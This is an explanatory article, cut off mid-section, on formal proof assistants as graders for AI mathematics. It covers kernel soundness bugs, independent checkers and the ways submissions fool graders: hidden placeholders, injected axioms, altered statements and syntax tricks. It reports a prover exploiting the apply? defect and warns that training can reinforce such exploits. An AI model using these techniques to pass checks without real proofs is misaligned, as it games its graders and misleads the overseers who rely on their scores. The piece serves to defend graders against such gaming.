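# Formal proof assistants as verifiers for grading AI mathematics and code

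## What a proof assistant checks and how it is used as a grader

A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and mechanically checks every step of the proofs. Computer scientists have built such systems since the late 1960s, at first to catch errors in human mathematics and critical software. In recent years, AI researchers have used them as graders. A model submits a formal proof, the software accepts or rejects it, and the result is turned into a score without anyone reading the proof. The most important proof assistants for this work are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Verification-aware languages such as Dafny and Verus do a similar job for computer programs by checking code against a specification, which is a formal description of what the program must do.

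### One theorem from statement to verdict

A pen-and-paper proof that n ≤ n·n for every natural number n has two cases. If n is 0, both sides equal 0. Otherwise n is k + 1 for some natural number k, so n·n equals n·k + n, which is at least n because n·k cannot be negative.

In Lean, whoever poses the problem first writes the formal statement:

```lean
theorem le_square (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n
```

Here `le_square` is a name, `(n : Nat)` declares n to be an arbitrary natural number (0 included), and the claim follows the last colon. Lean treats a proposition as a type and an object of that type as its proof. *Lecture 2* (2026), from a university course on Lean, explains this convention for beginners. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has a given type, a kind of check that compilers do routinely.

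A person or a model then supplies the proof, usually as a list of tactics, commands that each build a part of it:

```lean
theorem le_square (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := by
  cases n with
  | zero => exact Nat.le_refl 0
  | succ k =>
    rw [Nat.mul_add_one]
    exact Nat.le_add_left (k + 1) ((k + 1) * k)
```

The tactic `cases` splits the problem as the paper proof does. For zero, the lemma `Nat.le_refl` supplies 0 ≤ 0. For k + 1, the goal is k + 1 ≤ (k + 1)·(k + 1). The tactic `rw` rewrites the right-hand side with the lemma n·(m + 1) = n·m + n, which leaves k + 1 ≤ (k + 1)·k + (k + 1). The lemma `Nat.le_add_left`, which states that n ≤ m + n, then closes the goal. The lemmas for this second case come from Lean's *Init.Data.Nat.Basic*, a file of elementary facts that ships with the system. In practice nobody would write this proof out again, because Mathlib, the shared library of Lean definitions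 and theorems, already contains the result as `Nat.le_mul_self`. Its proof in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Init* has the same two cases and proves the second with `simp`, a tactic that automatically tries a stock of simplifying lemmas.

A tactic block is a program that Lean runs while it processes the file, as Lean's *Interlude* on tactics explains, and what the program produces is the proof term, the fully explicit proof object. For this theorem a suitable term is:

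```lean
fun n => Nat.casesAuxOn (motive := fun m => m ≤ m * m) n
  (Nat.le_refl 0)
  (fun k => Nat.le_add_left (k + 1) ((k + 1) * k))
```

(Lean builds a somewhat longer term from the script above, because `rw` leaves an explicit equality step.) The term is a function that takes any n and returns a proof that n ≤ n·n. `Nat.casesAuxOn` is the rule of case analysis, which combines a proof for 0 with a method that turns any k into a proof for k + 1. An author can write such a term by hand or let tactics build it. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* stresses that both are the same kind of proof, since the kernel receives a term either way.

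The kernel is the small program that decides whether to accept the proof. It works out the type of each piece of the term and compares it with the type that the statement requires. In one branch, `Nat.le_refl 0` proves 0 ≤ 0 where the case requires 0 ≤ 0·0; the kernel evaluates 0·0 to 0, so the two match. The other branch proves k + 1 ≤ (k + 1)·k + (k + 1) where the case requires k + 1 ≤ (k + 1)·(k + 1); these match once the kernel unfolds the definition of multiplication, so it accepts the proof.

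Suppose the author had cited `Nat.le_add_right` (n ≤ n + k) in the last line instead. That yields k + 1 ≤ (k + 1) + (k + 1)·k, which a mathematician would read as the same inequality with the summands swapped. The kernel rejects it because unfolding definitions does not turn one sum into the other when k is a variable, and the author has not cited the lemma that addition is commutative. A rejection means only that the term does not prove the statement. The theorem may still be true, and the idea behind the attempt may be fine.

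*Lecture 5 — Advanced Lean* lists three stages that come before the kernel check. Lean parses the file's text, expands its abbreviations, and "elaborates" it, filling in whatever the author left implicit, such as which multiplication `*` stands for. The kernel never handles the text itself, so a submission that interferes with the earlier stages can change what reaches the kernel. This matters when an AI system under test writes the file.

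### Why graders want this

Finding the proof above meant choosing the case split, the rewriting lemma and the closing lemma from a large library. A hard theorem presents thousands of such choices, and most are dead ends that take a long time to recognize. No general procedure can decide which statements of arithmetic have a proof. Checking a proof, however, is mechanical. The checker goes through a finite term, and the amount of computation, which can be large, depends on the term's length and the calculations inside it.

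Human checking scales much worse. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. AI systems worsen the bottleneck because they write plausible proofs faster than experts can read them, and some of these proofs are too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the extreme case, in which an Anthropic mathematician released roughly 17 million lines of Lean in November 2026 as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's developers declared full confidence in the proof a day later.

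The same article addresses the worry that one computer is grading another's work. It answers that a language model is statistical while a proof checker follows fixed rules literally, and that several independent versions of the kernel exist, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. This argument seems right for the kernel, but it does not cover the other parts of a grader, where most of the known problems occur.

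### The systems

Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft Research. Its logic is a version of the Calculus of Constructions with inductive types, which uses one language for statements, proofs and programs. According to the official Lean textbook, this logic is strong enough for almost any conventional theorem. Most recent AI work on formal mathematics uses Lean, in large part because of Mathlib, a mathematics library that the Lean community started in 2017. Mathlib already defines concepts such as prime numbers and continuous functions, so a grader can state a problem about them in a line or two. If a problem needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, someone has to write and check them first.

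Lawrence Paulson wrote the first version of Isabelle at Cambridge in 1986, and Tobias Nipkow's group in Munich later developed it with him. Most users work in its higher-order logic. Unlike Lean, Isabelle protects its theorems by representing them as a kind of data that only the kernel's inference rules can create, so it does not need to store full proof terms. It has strong automatic proof search.

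Work on Rocq began in 1984 at the French research institute Inria. Its logic is closely related to Lean's, and its kernel also checks proof terms. Georges Gonthier used it to check a proof of the four-colour theorem, and Xavier Leroy's group used it to build CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness.

In a verification-aware language such as Dafny or Verus, the programmer writes a specification alongside the program. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the specification would require the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. The tool converts the code and specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether such formulas can be satisfied. The programmer adds hints, such as loop invariants, where the solver cannot complete a proof on its own. A proof assistant uses a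 small kernel to check a proof that the user supplies, whereas in Dafny or Verus the solver does most of the proving and normally leaves no proof term for a kernel to check. The solver and the conversion into formulas are therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a positive verdict to be reliable. The two families overlap, since Lean is also a programming language and engineers use it to verify software.

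### The grader as a pipeline

In formal grading, someone first chooses a problem stated in ordinary mathematical language. A person, or a model doing autoformalization, translates it into a formal statement, which goes into a trusted challenge file. The model under test receives the statement and returns a solution file containing a proposed proof. The tested model supplies only this file. The checker passes or fails it, and the grader turns the verdicts into a score. A formal proof with one gap earns no credit, whereas a nearly complete solution at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) can earn most of the seven points.

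AI developers use this chain in three ways, and an error costs something different in each.

- **Benchmark scoring.** A laboratory runs a model on a fixed set of formal statements and reports the share it proves, often with many attempts per problem, since the checker picks out a success at no human cost. One false accept among 500 problems moves the score by 0.2 percentage points.
- **Reward in training.** In reinforcement learning the model makes many attempts, and training makes the accepted kind more likely. Google DeepMind trained its prover AlphaProof this way. If the checker has a loophole and the model stumbles on it, training strengthens the exploit just as it would a good proof technique.
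- **Certification of new results.** A person or a company claims a theorem that nobody has proved before, and the checker's verdict stands in for a referee's. Here a single false accept is the whole failure.

In their reference manual, the Lean developers distinguish "honest" proof attempts, which may contain mistakes and bugs, from "malicious" ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit the system. They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, a classification that concerns how much checking the proofs need, not the model's intentions. They consider the editor's tick marks enough for everyday use, but recommend their strictest procedure for proof marketplaces, high-reward competitions and "unaligned AI".

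### From early benchmarks to the proofs of 2026

Researchers began to score learned provers on large formal collections around 2019 with CoqGym, which drew on tens of thousands of human-written Coq proofs. miniF2F followed in 2021 with 488 school and olympiad problems in several formal languages. The main dates since then come from *About*, a timeline kept by the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. Lean FRO has an interest in the story, and its timeline mostly repeats what the companies announced. In July 2024 AlphaProof reached silver-medal level on that year's IMO problems, which people had translated into Lean by hand. A year later Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold level. According to the January 2026 entry, AxiomProver solved 8 of 12 problems during the Putnam, a North American university contest. By then the targets had shifted from contest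 problems with known answers to open ones. Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems in May 2026, and Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib organizations certified the statement and the proof separately.

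### What a positive verdict guarantees

They had reason to certify two things, because a positive verdict carries a conditional guarantee. If the checker accepts a submission, the intended theorem is proved, provided that:

1. the formal statement means what the poser of the problem intended;
2. the axioms that the proof uses are acceptable;
3. the checker is sound, so that it accepts no invalid proof;
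4. what the checker examined is what the grader asked for and the model submitted.

Each can fail even for n ≤ n·n.

**Condition 1, the statement.** Suppose the poser meant all positive fractions but wrote `Nat`. The intended claim is false, since one half is larger than its square, one quarter, yet the proof above still passes. A slip can also cause false rejects. If the poser writes `<` instead of `≤`, the claim fails for 0 and 1, so no honest submission can pass. No kernel can detect either slip. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the claim in the file, but not that this claim is the Riemann hypothesis. It helps when other people have written the statement in advance, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had done for the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

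**Condition 2, the axioms.** Lean lets any file declare a new axiom. A submission could declare `axiom shortcut (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n` and then "prove" the theorem by citing it. The kernel would accept this proof because the conclusion does follow from what the file assumes. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, so it would reveal `shortcut`. The Lean developers regard three axioms as standard: equivalent propositions are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and related elements become equal in a quotient. An unfinished proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`, named after Lean's placeholder `sorry`.

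**Condition 3, the checker.** The logic must be consistent, and the program must implement it correctly. Kernels have had bugs, though few.

The fourth condition is that the submitted statement matches the one in the challenge file. A model could return `theorem le_square (n : Nat) (h : n ≤ n * n) : n ≤ n * n := h`. The theorem has the right name and conclusion, and the proof is valid, but the extra hypothesis `h` assumes what was to be proved. The grader has to compare the statements in the solution and challenge files, and it must run the comparison where the submission cannot interfere with it.

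Conditions 2 to 4 concern whether the proof is valid, and engineering can do a great deal to ensure they hold. Condition 1 concerns whether the statement is the intended one, which someone has to judge by reading the statement and its definitions. The guarantee does not cover whether anyone learns from the result. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers who advises the Lean FRO, told the Simons Foundation that a paper submitted to a journal is judged on whether it is correct and whether it is interesting, but Lean evaluates only correctness, so it will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

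## The kernel and how far a proof checker can be trusted

If a kernel accepts one invalid proof, any score or certificate that depends on it may be wrong. Designers of proof assistants therefore keep the kernel small and put everything else outside it, so that people need to trust only a modest amount of code. In the summer of 2026, however, people working with AI models found five faults in Lean's trusted code within about a month.

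### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean and Rocq follow the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who designed the Automath system in the late 1960s. A proof assistant satisfies the criterion if it produces complete proof objects that a small, independent program can check. Nobody then has to trust the tactics, however complicated they are. Lean's elaborator also has its own type checker. Carneiro (2024) described the kernel's type checker as a backup in case the elaborator, which is much bigger and more likely to have bugs, goes wrong.

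Most of the kernel's rules are simple. For example, if f has type A → B and a has type A, then f a has type B. In logical terms, a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A give a proof of B. The rules for definitional equality, universes and inductive types are more difficult.

Two expressions are definitionally equal if one turns into the other by unfolding definitions and computing, as 0·0 turned into 0 in the earlier example. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal (proof irrelevance). No algorithm can decide every case of Lean's definitional equality, so the kernel uses a test that may miss some equal pairs but must never accept an unequal pair. Because of proof irrelevance, the kernel must also prevent terms from extracting data from a proof. For example, "some natural number exists" can be proved by giving 0 or by giving 1. Lean treats these proofs as equal,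 so if a term could read the number back out of them, it would follow that 0 = 1.

Lean and Rocq sort types into an infinite series of levels, called universes, to prevent a version of Russell's paradox. Every type in these systems has a type, and a type of all types, including itself, would make the logic inconsistent. Each universe therefore belongs to the next one up. A definition can leave its level as a variable, so the kernel has to compare expressions such as max(u, v + 1) without knowing u and v.

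An author introduces an inductive type by listing its constructors, the ways to build its members. For instance, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. From this list the kernel generates the type's recursor, which is the rule for case analysis and induction, and the equations by which the recursor computes. The kernel also has to reject declarations that would lead to a contradiction. An example is a type `Bad` whose only constructor takes a proof that `Bad` is empty. Any member would contain a proof that no member exists, so `Bad` must be empty. But the constructor could then use the proof of that fact to build a member. The kernel excludes such types by checking where the new type occurs in its own constructors.

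Isabelle's protected theorems come from the LCF approach. Robin Milner pioneered this approach, which lets users write their own proof-finding code without compromising correctness, as Paulson explained in *Computational Logic* (2017). Each inference rule is a function on theorems. For example, one rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A tactic may run any search, but it can obtain a theorem only by calling these functions. The programming language enforces this restriction, so the language's implementation is also part of the trusted base.

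Isabelle also keeps inductive types out of the kernel. Ordinary code constructs them from simpler definitions and proves their induction rules, so a mistake in that code should cause a failure rather than a false theorem. The drawback of the LCF approach is that an outsider normally has no proof object to recheck with a second program.

### Soundness bugs in Rocq and Isabelle

A soundness bug lets a system accept a proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. A single such proof is enough to prove any statement, because `False` implies everything.

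Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites a list of critical bugs published by Rocq's developers. One entry concerns a fast evaluator that the kernel uses for heavy computations. In a type with more than 256 constructors, the evaluator could treat two different constructors as the same. Because different constructors are provably unequal, this made it possible to prove `False`. Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found the bug, and the developers fixed it.

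Isabelle's best-known soundness bug came from how it checked definitions. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that its checks for circularity missed dependencies that ran through types. A user could declare a truth value c without defining it, define a type T from the set {true, c}, and then define c as "T has more than one member". If c is true, the set contains only true, so T has one member and c is false. If c is false, the set has two members, so c is true. Each definition looked harmless alone, but together they made it possible to prove `False`. Isabelle now tracks dependencies through both constants and types and rejects cycles. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about Lean's recent troubles, doesn't claim that Isabelle is better in this respect and concedes that a monstrous new bug may turn up tomorrow.

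### Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026

According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. His work on verifying the Lean 4 kernel later exposed one there.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers patched a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For one kind of declaration, the kernel had failed to check that the body contained no stray variables. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, plays down the danger because an exploit needs a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

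The next bug, which was worse, allowed Ramana Kumar to publish a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture is an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, published on Leonardo de Moura's website, traces the error to nested inductive types, in which the new type occurs inside an existing one, such as a tree whose children form a list of trees. To process such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If none of the outer type's constructors mentioned one of its parameters, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the argument supplied for it.

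An attacker could put an ill-typed expression there and derive `False`. Lean's front end catches the expression in ordinary source code, but a program can pass the declaration directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the exploit worked even against Comparator, the Lean FRO's tool for judging untrusted proofs.

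The developers then reviewed the kernel more broadly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, including the two earlier fixes. It classes five of the twelve as soundness fixes. Two of the five bugs they fixed affected Comparator users who did not also run an external checker. One was the Collatz bug, and the other was a failure to recognize universe levels that can turn out to be the level of propositions.

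Three more reports came from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the faults in detail:

- **An order-dependent cache.** The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and merged them into groups. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal too. Because its test misses some equal pairs, a direct comparison of A and C could fail, so the answer depended on what the kernel had compared before. A crafted input used this to create a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed, and from it derived `False`. The developers now store each pair separately.
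- **A misclassified proposition.** Before the kernel lets a term extract data from an object, it must determine whether the object is a proof. If the relevant computation got stuck, the kernel answered "no" when it should have rejected the term. The term could then extract data from a proof, which leads to contradictions like 0 = 1 above. The kernel now insists on a definite answer.
- **An overflowing counter.** Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for running programs, counts the references to each object in 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow the counter, corrupt memory and extend this into a proof of `False`. The runtime now freezes any object whose counter overflows.

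The developers also made the kernel recheck the recursors it generates and capped the size of the numbers it computes. They required a newer version of GMP, an external arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) points out that Selsam's three exploits all need deliberately constructed input. They therefore matter little to a mathematician who checks her own work, but they matter more to a grader of AI submissions, because the same kind of model that writes the submissions has now found such inputs. The sudden cluster of discoveries does not show that Lean 4 is less reliable than Lean 3, because nobody had searched Lean 3 with tools like these. Each repair also removes a fault that might have gone unnoticed for years.

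Code outside the kernel can also make a false proof appear verified. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that exploited a low-level string function. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review tool, and says it is not a kernel soundness issue. The `apply?` defect that a DeepSeek prover exploited in 2025 was also outside the kernel. Rute's *A better Lean checker* (2025) notes that Lean users disagree about whether the command that lists a theorem's axioms belongs to the trusted base.

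### Independent checkers and shared mistakes

Under the de Bruijn criterion, an obvious remedy is to run a second checker written by someone else. Lean can export a proof to a file for this purpose. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, an independent kernel in Rust. In 2024 he also published a draft book on how to write another kernel, and Morrison and Bailey (2024) discussed the book on the Lean community's chat. Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean itself but derives directly from the official C++ code. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it likely shares some of the same bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

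The faults of 2026 only partly bear out the argument in Hindustan Times that separate kernels are unlikely to share a bug:

| Fault in the official kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in nested types | Did not have it | Had it |
| Order-dependent cache | Rejected both known exploits | No result reported |
| Misclassified proposition | Accepted the bogus proof | Believed not to have it |
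| Overflowing counter | Not affected | No result reported, but it runs on the Lean runtime |

Both the official kernel and the independently written checker misclassified the proposition, while the checker derived from the official code probably did not, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Two programmers who start from the same description of a logic can overlook the same awkward case, so writing a checker independently does not guarantee that it avoids the kernel's mistakes.

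If two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will accept about one invalid proof in a million. If the same bug causes the errors in both, they accept the same invalid proofs, and the second checker adds no protection. Real pairs of checkers fall somewhere between these two cases.

Even when checkers have independent bugs, using several offers less protection against an adversary, who can combine the bugs. Kumar's Collatz file passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda through two unrelated bugs. The official kernel did not inspect a certain expression. Nanoda inspected it but failed to verify a type name inside it, and the proof contained an expression that exploited this gap. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. According to the *Postmortem for Lean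 kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested instead that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file, so the second checker was still worth having. But the calculation above assumes that bad proofs arrive at random. A model rewarded whenever all the checkers accept a proof has an incentive to find the rare bad proof that passes them all.

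### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test bench that compares proof checkers. It runs each checker on invalid proofs, which the checker should reject, valid proofs, which it should accept, and corner cases with no expected answer. It ranks checkers by fewest false accepts, then fewest false rejects, then least time needed to check Mathlib. Declining a test that uses an unsupported feature does not count as an error.

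In February 2026, Breitner (2026) listed five checkers, three of them complete implementations. The round in progress in late November has 36 entries, including kernels in Haskell, COBOL, TeX and x86 assembly. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean make no errors on the 97 invalid proofs, but lean4lean wrongly rejects 7 of the 150 valid ones. Checking has also become faster. In the 2025 discussion of Rute's proposal, Bailey objected that rechecking a large body of Lean code was too slow for an AI training loop. The official kernel needs 33.7 minutes of computing time for all of Mathlib, but the fastest entry, nano-lean, needs 63 seconds, which makes a second check much faster.

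Nine entries accept at least one invalid proof, and six of them accept the same invalid file, which tests how nested types interact with proof irrelevance. These six include two pairs with closely related names, so they may be only four separate designs, but that is still a lot to share one subtle error. Another of the six is a kernel written in Vow, a language for AI agents. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepts two invalid proofs.

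Tests can reveal only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. Several of the Arena's test names, such as `nested-unused-param` and `proj-of-stuck-prop`, match the bugs of the summer. Passing those tests shows that a checker avoids the known faults, but it is weaker evidence that the checker avoids faults not yet discovered.

### Checkers with a proof of their own soundness

A mathematical proof about a checker can cover inputs that nobody has tested. *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) presents an early example, the Milawa prover, whose kernel is about 2,000 lines of Lisp. The verification shows that the inference rules are correct for the meaning of Milawa's logic, that the kernel's code implements those rules, and that a Lisp system of about 7,000 machine instructions runs the code correctly on a formal model of an x86-64 processor. The remaining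 assumptions are mainly that the processor model, the hardware and the prover that checked the verification are correct.

Later projects apply the idea to larger logics. Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, also has a correctness proof that covers its machine code. MetaRocq provides a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic and a Rocq proof that any term the checker accepts obeys the typing rules.

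The boldest claim for Lean is that two checkers, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Mint reported this in November 2026, citing the Lean and Mathlib organizations, but gave neither the exact theorem nor its assumptions. The claim could mean that the checkers accept only terms that obey Lean's typing rules or, more strongly, that they can never accept a proof of `False`, which also requires the rules themselves to be consistent. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026) noted in January that nobody had formalized a soundness proof for Lean's logic, so the stronger reading would mean a large advance in ten months.

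The Lean Kernel Arena's results are consistent with either reading. Neither con-leche nor con-ron accepts any of the 97 invalid proofs. Each declines 3 of them, along with 6 of the 150 valid proofs, including a large library called Cedar. Both can handle Mathlib, which takes con-leche 17 minutes and con-ron under 10. Con-leche's own library is also a test file, and the official kernel and many other checkers accept it. If that library contains the soundness proof, a bug in any single kernel is unlikely to have let a faulty version through.

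However, con-leche and con-ron should not count as two independent checks. In one corner case, both accept an input that every other checker rejects or declines, except for a variant of con-ron and an assembly-language kernel called con-agua, which also accept it. This strongly suggests that the four share a common design. Comparing con-leche and con-ron can still expose a fault in one program's compiler or runtime, which a proof about the checker's source code may not cover. The overflowing counter was such a fault. It was in the Lean runtime, beneath the kernel's logic, so a proof that treats a Lean program as a mathematical function would not have ruled it out.

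### Why every soundness proof assumes something

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what Lean can prove about its own checker, however well the checker is engineered. Paulson's *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states that if a sufficiently strong formal system proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Suppose someone proved in Lean, from the standard axioms alone, that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of `False`. Since that checker accepts every valid Lean proof, the result would imply that Lean has no valid proof of `False`. Lean would then have proved its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent.

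One way around the limit is to assume something stronger than the logic being verified. Carneiro had shown earlier that Lean is consistent relative to ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, together with n inaccessible cardinals for every finite n. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Candle's theorem likewise assumes a sufficiently rich universe of sets. MetaRocq assumes that every computation in Rocq's logic terminates. This property implies consistency, so Rocq cannot prove it about itself.

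A developer can also prove a weaker claim, such as that the checker follows the typing rules. Gödel's theorem does not forbid this, because the claim does not imply that the rules are consistent. Another option is to restrict what the checker accepts. Any single Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, and for each fixed n, Lean can use a higher universe to prove that the logic restricted to the first n universes is consistent. It cannot prove this for all n at once. If the proofs about con-leche and con-ron are Lean proofs from the standard axioms, they must limit either what they claim or what the checkers accept. Without either limit, they would need an extra assumption.

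These logical assumptions are probably the safest part of the trusted base. Set theorists have studied inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction. The *Postmortem* describes the Collatz bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The other Lean faults that summer were also ordinary programming mistakes, such as a missing check or a counter that was too small.

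## How a submission can pass without proving the theorem

The kernel exploits of summer 2026 needed carefully constructed inputs. A submission can often fool a grader with much less effort, even when the kernel works as intended. Suppose a naive grader compiles the solution file, checks that it contains a theorem with the right name, perhaps searches the text for the word `sorry`, and passes the file if Lean reports no error. This grader can miss placeholders, added axioms, calculations that the kernel never repeats, altered statements, theorems that bypass the kernel, and code that runs during compilation.

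### Placeholders

Authors write long formal proofs in pieces, so proof assistants let them leave gaps. In Lean, `sorry` closes any goal. Lean issues a warning rather than an error, so compilation succeeds even if the entire proof of n ≤ n·n is `sorry`.

Checking for warnings on the main theorem isn't enough either. An author could move the harder case, k + 1 ≤ (k + 1)·(k + 1), into a separate lemma, leave the lemma unproved and cite it in the main proof. Lean attaches the warning to the lemma, and the editor still shows the double tick for a proved theorem beside the main theorem. According to Lean's reference manual, this tick means only that the kernel accepted a proof of the theorem from the other theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

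Rocq's `Admitted` ends an unfinished proof and records its statement as an axiom, which later proofs can cite. Isabelle's `sorry` creates a theorem through an oracle, which is code whose results Isabelle accepts as theorems without deriving them by the kernel's inference rules. Other oracles have legitimate uses, such as running compiled code. Isabelle rejects `sorry` when it builds a project in batch mode unless the `quick_and_dirty` option is on, so a grader has to prevent the submission from turning it on. Dafny and Verus also have ways to skip a proof.

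The remedy is to ask the proof assistant what the finished theorem depends on.

### What an axiom report shows

Lean's `#print axioms` follows a theorem through every lemma and definition it uses, so it also finds a `sorry` hidden in a lemma. For the complete proof of n ≤ n·n in the first section, it prints:

```
'le_square' does not depend on any axioms
```

If the author leaves a placeholder in this proof, or in a lemma that it cites, it prints:

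```
'le_square' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Most theorems in Mathlib need at least one of the three standard axioms from the first section, so a list of axioms is not in itself a bad sign. They appear in the report as `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. With `propext`, an author can replace "n is even" with the equivalent "n + 2 is even" anywhere in a formula. `Quot.sound` lets an author build a type of fractions in which 1/2 and 2/4 are equal. `Classical.choice`, together with the other two, implies that every proposition is either true or false, which ordinary proofs by contradiction rely on.

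Carneiro's result on the consistency of Lean's logic covers all three axioms. The proof of n ≤ n·n needs none of them because it uses only elementary facts about natural numbers. If the author had used one of Mathlib's more powerful automatic tactics, the axiom report would probably list some of them, and the proof would be just as good.

Rocq and Isabelle have similar reports, but with important differences:

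| | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | `sorry` | `Admitted` | `sorry` |
| Command that declares an axiom | `axiom` | `Axiom` | `axiomatization` |
| Command that prints the report | `#print axioms` | `Print Assumptions` | `thm_oracles` |
| Entry for a placeholder | `sorryAx` | Name of the unproved lemma | `skip_proof` |
| Does the report list added axioms? | Yes | Yes | No |

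Rocq prints "Closed under the global context" for a proof that uses no axioms. An admitted lemma looks the same in this output as a declared axiom, so a grader can't just search for one special name. Rocq's logic doesn't include the principle that every proposition is true or false. Mathematicians who want it import it as an axiom, so the grader has to decide which imported axioms to allow. In Isabelle, `thm_oracles` covers only oracles, so a grader needs a separate check for new axioms.

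### Added axioms

The simplest example, from the first section, is a file that declares n ≤ n·n as an axiom and then cites it. Lean compiles this file without a warning, and the naive grader finds a theorem with the right name and a short proof.

A submission can pass by adding an axiom and relying on it instead of proving the theorem, which *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls axiom injection. The paper points out that this works wherever the axiom is declared, so graders should forbid axioms in the problem files and in every module they import. An axiom left in a benchmark's own files lets every model pass without proving the theorem, even if the model adds no axioms itself.

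Tactics and other Lean extensions are programs that can add declarations, including axioms, while Lean builds the file. A person who reads the source might therefore find no axiom, although the compiled file contains one.

A grader can detect both kinds by comparing the axiom report with a list of permitted axioms. A list of forbidden names is much weaker because whoever adds an axiom also chooses its name. LeanParanoia, an open-source tool for checking Lean proofs, permits only the three standard axioms by default.

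### Why a search for banned words fails

A text search can miss an incomplete proof, though it needs only a line of code and runs before Lean does. Whether a proof is complete depends on the proof term and everything the term refers to, and Lean's extensible syntax allows the text that produces a term to take almost any form. A file can define a new command with a harmless name that expands into a forbidden one, import a module that contains the placeholder, or call a tactic that inserts it.

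The `apply?` defect from the previous section shows how this can happen by accident. `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might close a goal and suggests them, and it can leave a placeholder where it finds no complete proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, the placeholder and a mismatch between universe levels could together suppress the usual warning. Lean then appeared to accept the proof, although no theorem had passed the normal kernel check. This could happen even if the word `sorry` appeared nowhere in the file.

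Searching the text for banned words can also reject valid proofs. A comment can contain "axiom" in a mention of the axiom of choice, or "sorry" in an apology for a clumsy argument. To strip comments before searching, the grader must parse Lean correctly, but a submission can change how Lean parses the rest of the file.

Searching the source text can still be useful as an extra filter. LeanParanoia rejects submissions containing phrases such as `local notation` and `local instance`, but it also inspects the compiled theorem.

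### Native evaluation

Running a program can settle some propositions. For example, to prove that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, an author can write a primality test, prove that the test is correct, and run it on this number. The tactic `decide` has Lean evaluate the program by the rules of its logic, and the kernel repeats the evaluation when it checks the proof. This is safe but can be far too slow for a large calculation.

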